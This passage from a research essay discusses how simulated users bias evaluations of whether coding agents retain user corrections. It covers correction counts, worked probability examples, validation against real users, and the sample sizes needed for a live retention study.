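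Simulated users' politeness could raise or lower retention scores. An agent may store "Would you mind tidying up next time? Thanks!" as a mild preference and drop it while working on a task. An angry correction might make the rule more prominent, or it might lead the agent to record something too broad. Polite simulated users may also issue fewer corrections in total. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated users with 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains and found that simulated users struggle to reproduce the friction that real people introduce, which could make chatbot evaluations in general too optimistic. In a retention test, however, fewer corrections would teach the agent less, which would lower its score.

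The last bias can reverse a ranking. In *SWE-Together*, the strongest agent, Claude Opus 4.8, received an average of 1.38 corrections per task, and the weakest, MiniMax-2.7, received 2.17. These figures count each vague expression of doubt as a fifth of a correction. Across seven models, those with higher success rates tended to receive fewer corrections (a correlation of −0.92).

Suppose two agents each have a 20% chance of saving a lasting rule against leaving debug files whenever a user complains about them. Without the rule, one agent leaves debug files on 20% of tasks and the other on 80%. After 12 learning tasks with a simulated user who objects every time this happens, the first agent has saved the rule with probability 1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.2)^12, or 39%, and the second with probability 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.2)^12, or 88%. If both always follow the rule once they have saved it, their normalised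 scores will be about 0.39 and 0.88, although they learn equally well from each complaint.

Real users probably give a careless agent more corrections too, so this isn't wholly an artefact. The 0.39 and 0.88 are fair estimates of what users would experience after 12 tasks, but misleading measures of how well each agent uses a correction. In the TellOnce evaluation, the same mechanism probably put TellOnce at a disadvantage, since a system that learns early later violates fewer preferences and so receives fewer corrections.

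### Controls, validation and live users

Simulators make it practical to compare systems under the same conditions. In the TellOnce evaluation, every memory system had the same profiles, learning tasks and task order. Overly clear corrections would distort the differences between systems only if they helped some more than others. They may, because a system that ignores vague complaints gains more from clear ones than a system that saves everything. Repeating the comparison with short, vague complaints would show whether the ranking holds.

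An experimenter can also limit how many corrections the simulated user gives. The TellOnce evaluation allows one per question, which stops the simulated user from going back and forth until the answer is perfect. An agent that makes more mistakes still receives more corrections in total. Planting the same mistake and complaint in every agent's history would equalise the total.

Validation should match the simulator's purpose. According to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), the ultimate measure is whether a simulator predicts how systems perform with real users, and for evaluation the main criterion is whether it helps to identify the better system. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to training by training assistants against different simulators and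 measuring how each assistant performs with people. Google Research's *ConvApparel* trains a simulator only on conversations with a good agent and then pairs it with a bad one that was not in its training data. A faithful simulator should show frustration, as people did. An equivalent test for retention would pair the simulator with an agent that repeats a corrected mistake and check whether it objects to the repeat as often as real users do.

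Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Researchers should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

Checking retention with real people requires participants who return for later sessions. Kim and colleagues came close with 16 users of coding agents, who supplied their own recorded sessions and read simulated replays with three agents. Afterwards, 14 changed their ranking of the agents, and 10 changed their first choice. But the participants read the replays instead of working with the agents, and the study didn't test whether an agent kept a correction from one session to the next.

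A live retention study could give each participant two sessions a few days apart, with the agent's saved memory switched on in the second session for half of them. The second session would include a task likely to trigger the mistake from the first. Detecting a difference between 60% and 80% compliance requires 80 people per group, or 160 in total, far fewer than the 451 who played customers. However, only participants who saw the mistake and complained about it would count, so if half of them did, the study would need about 320 people.
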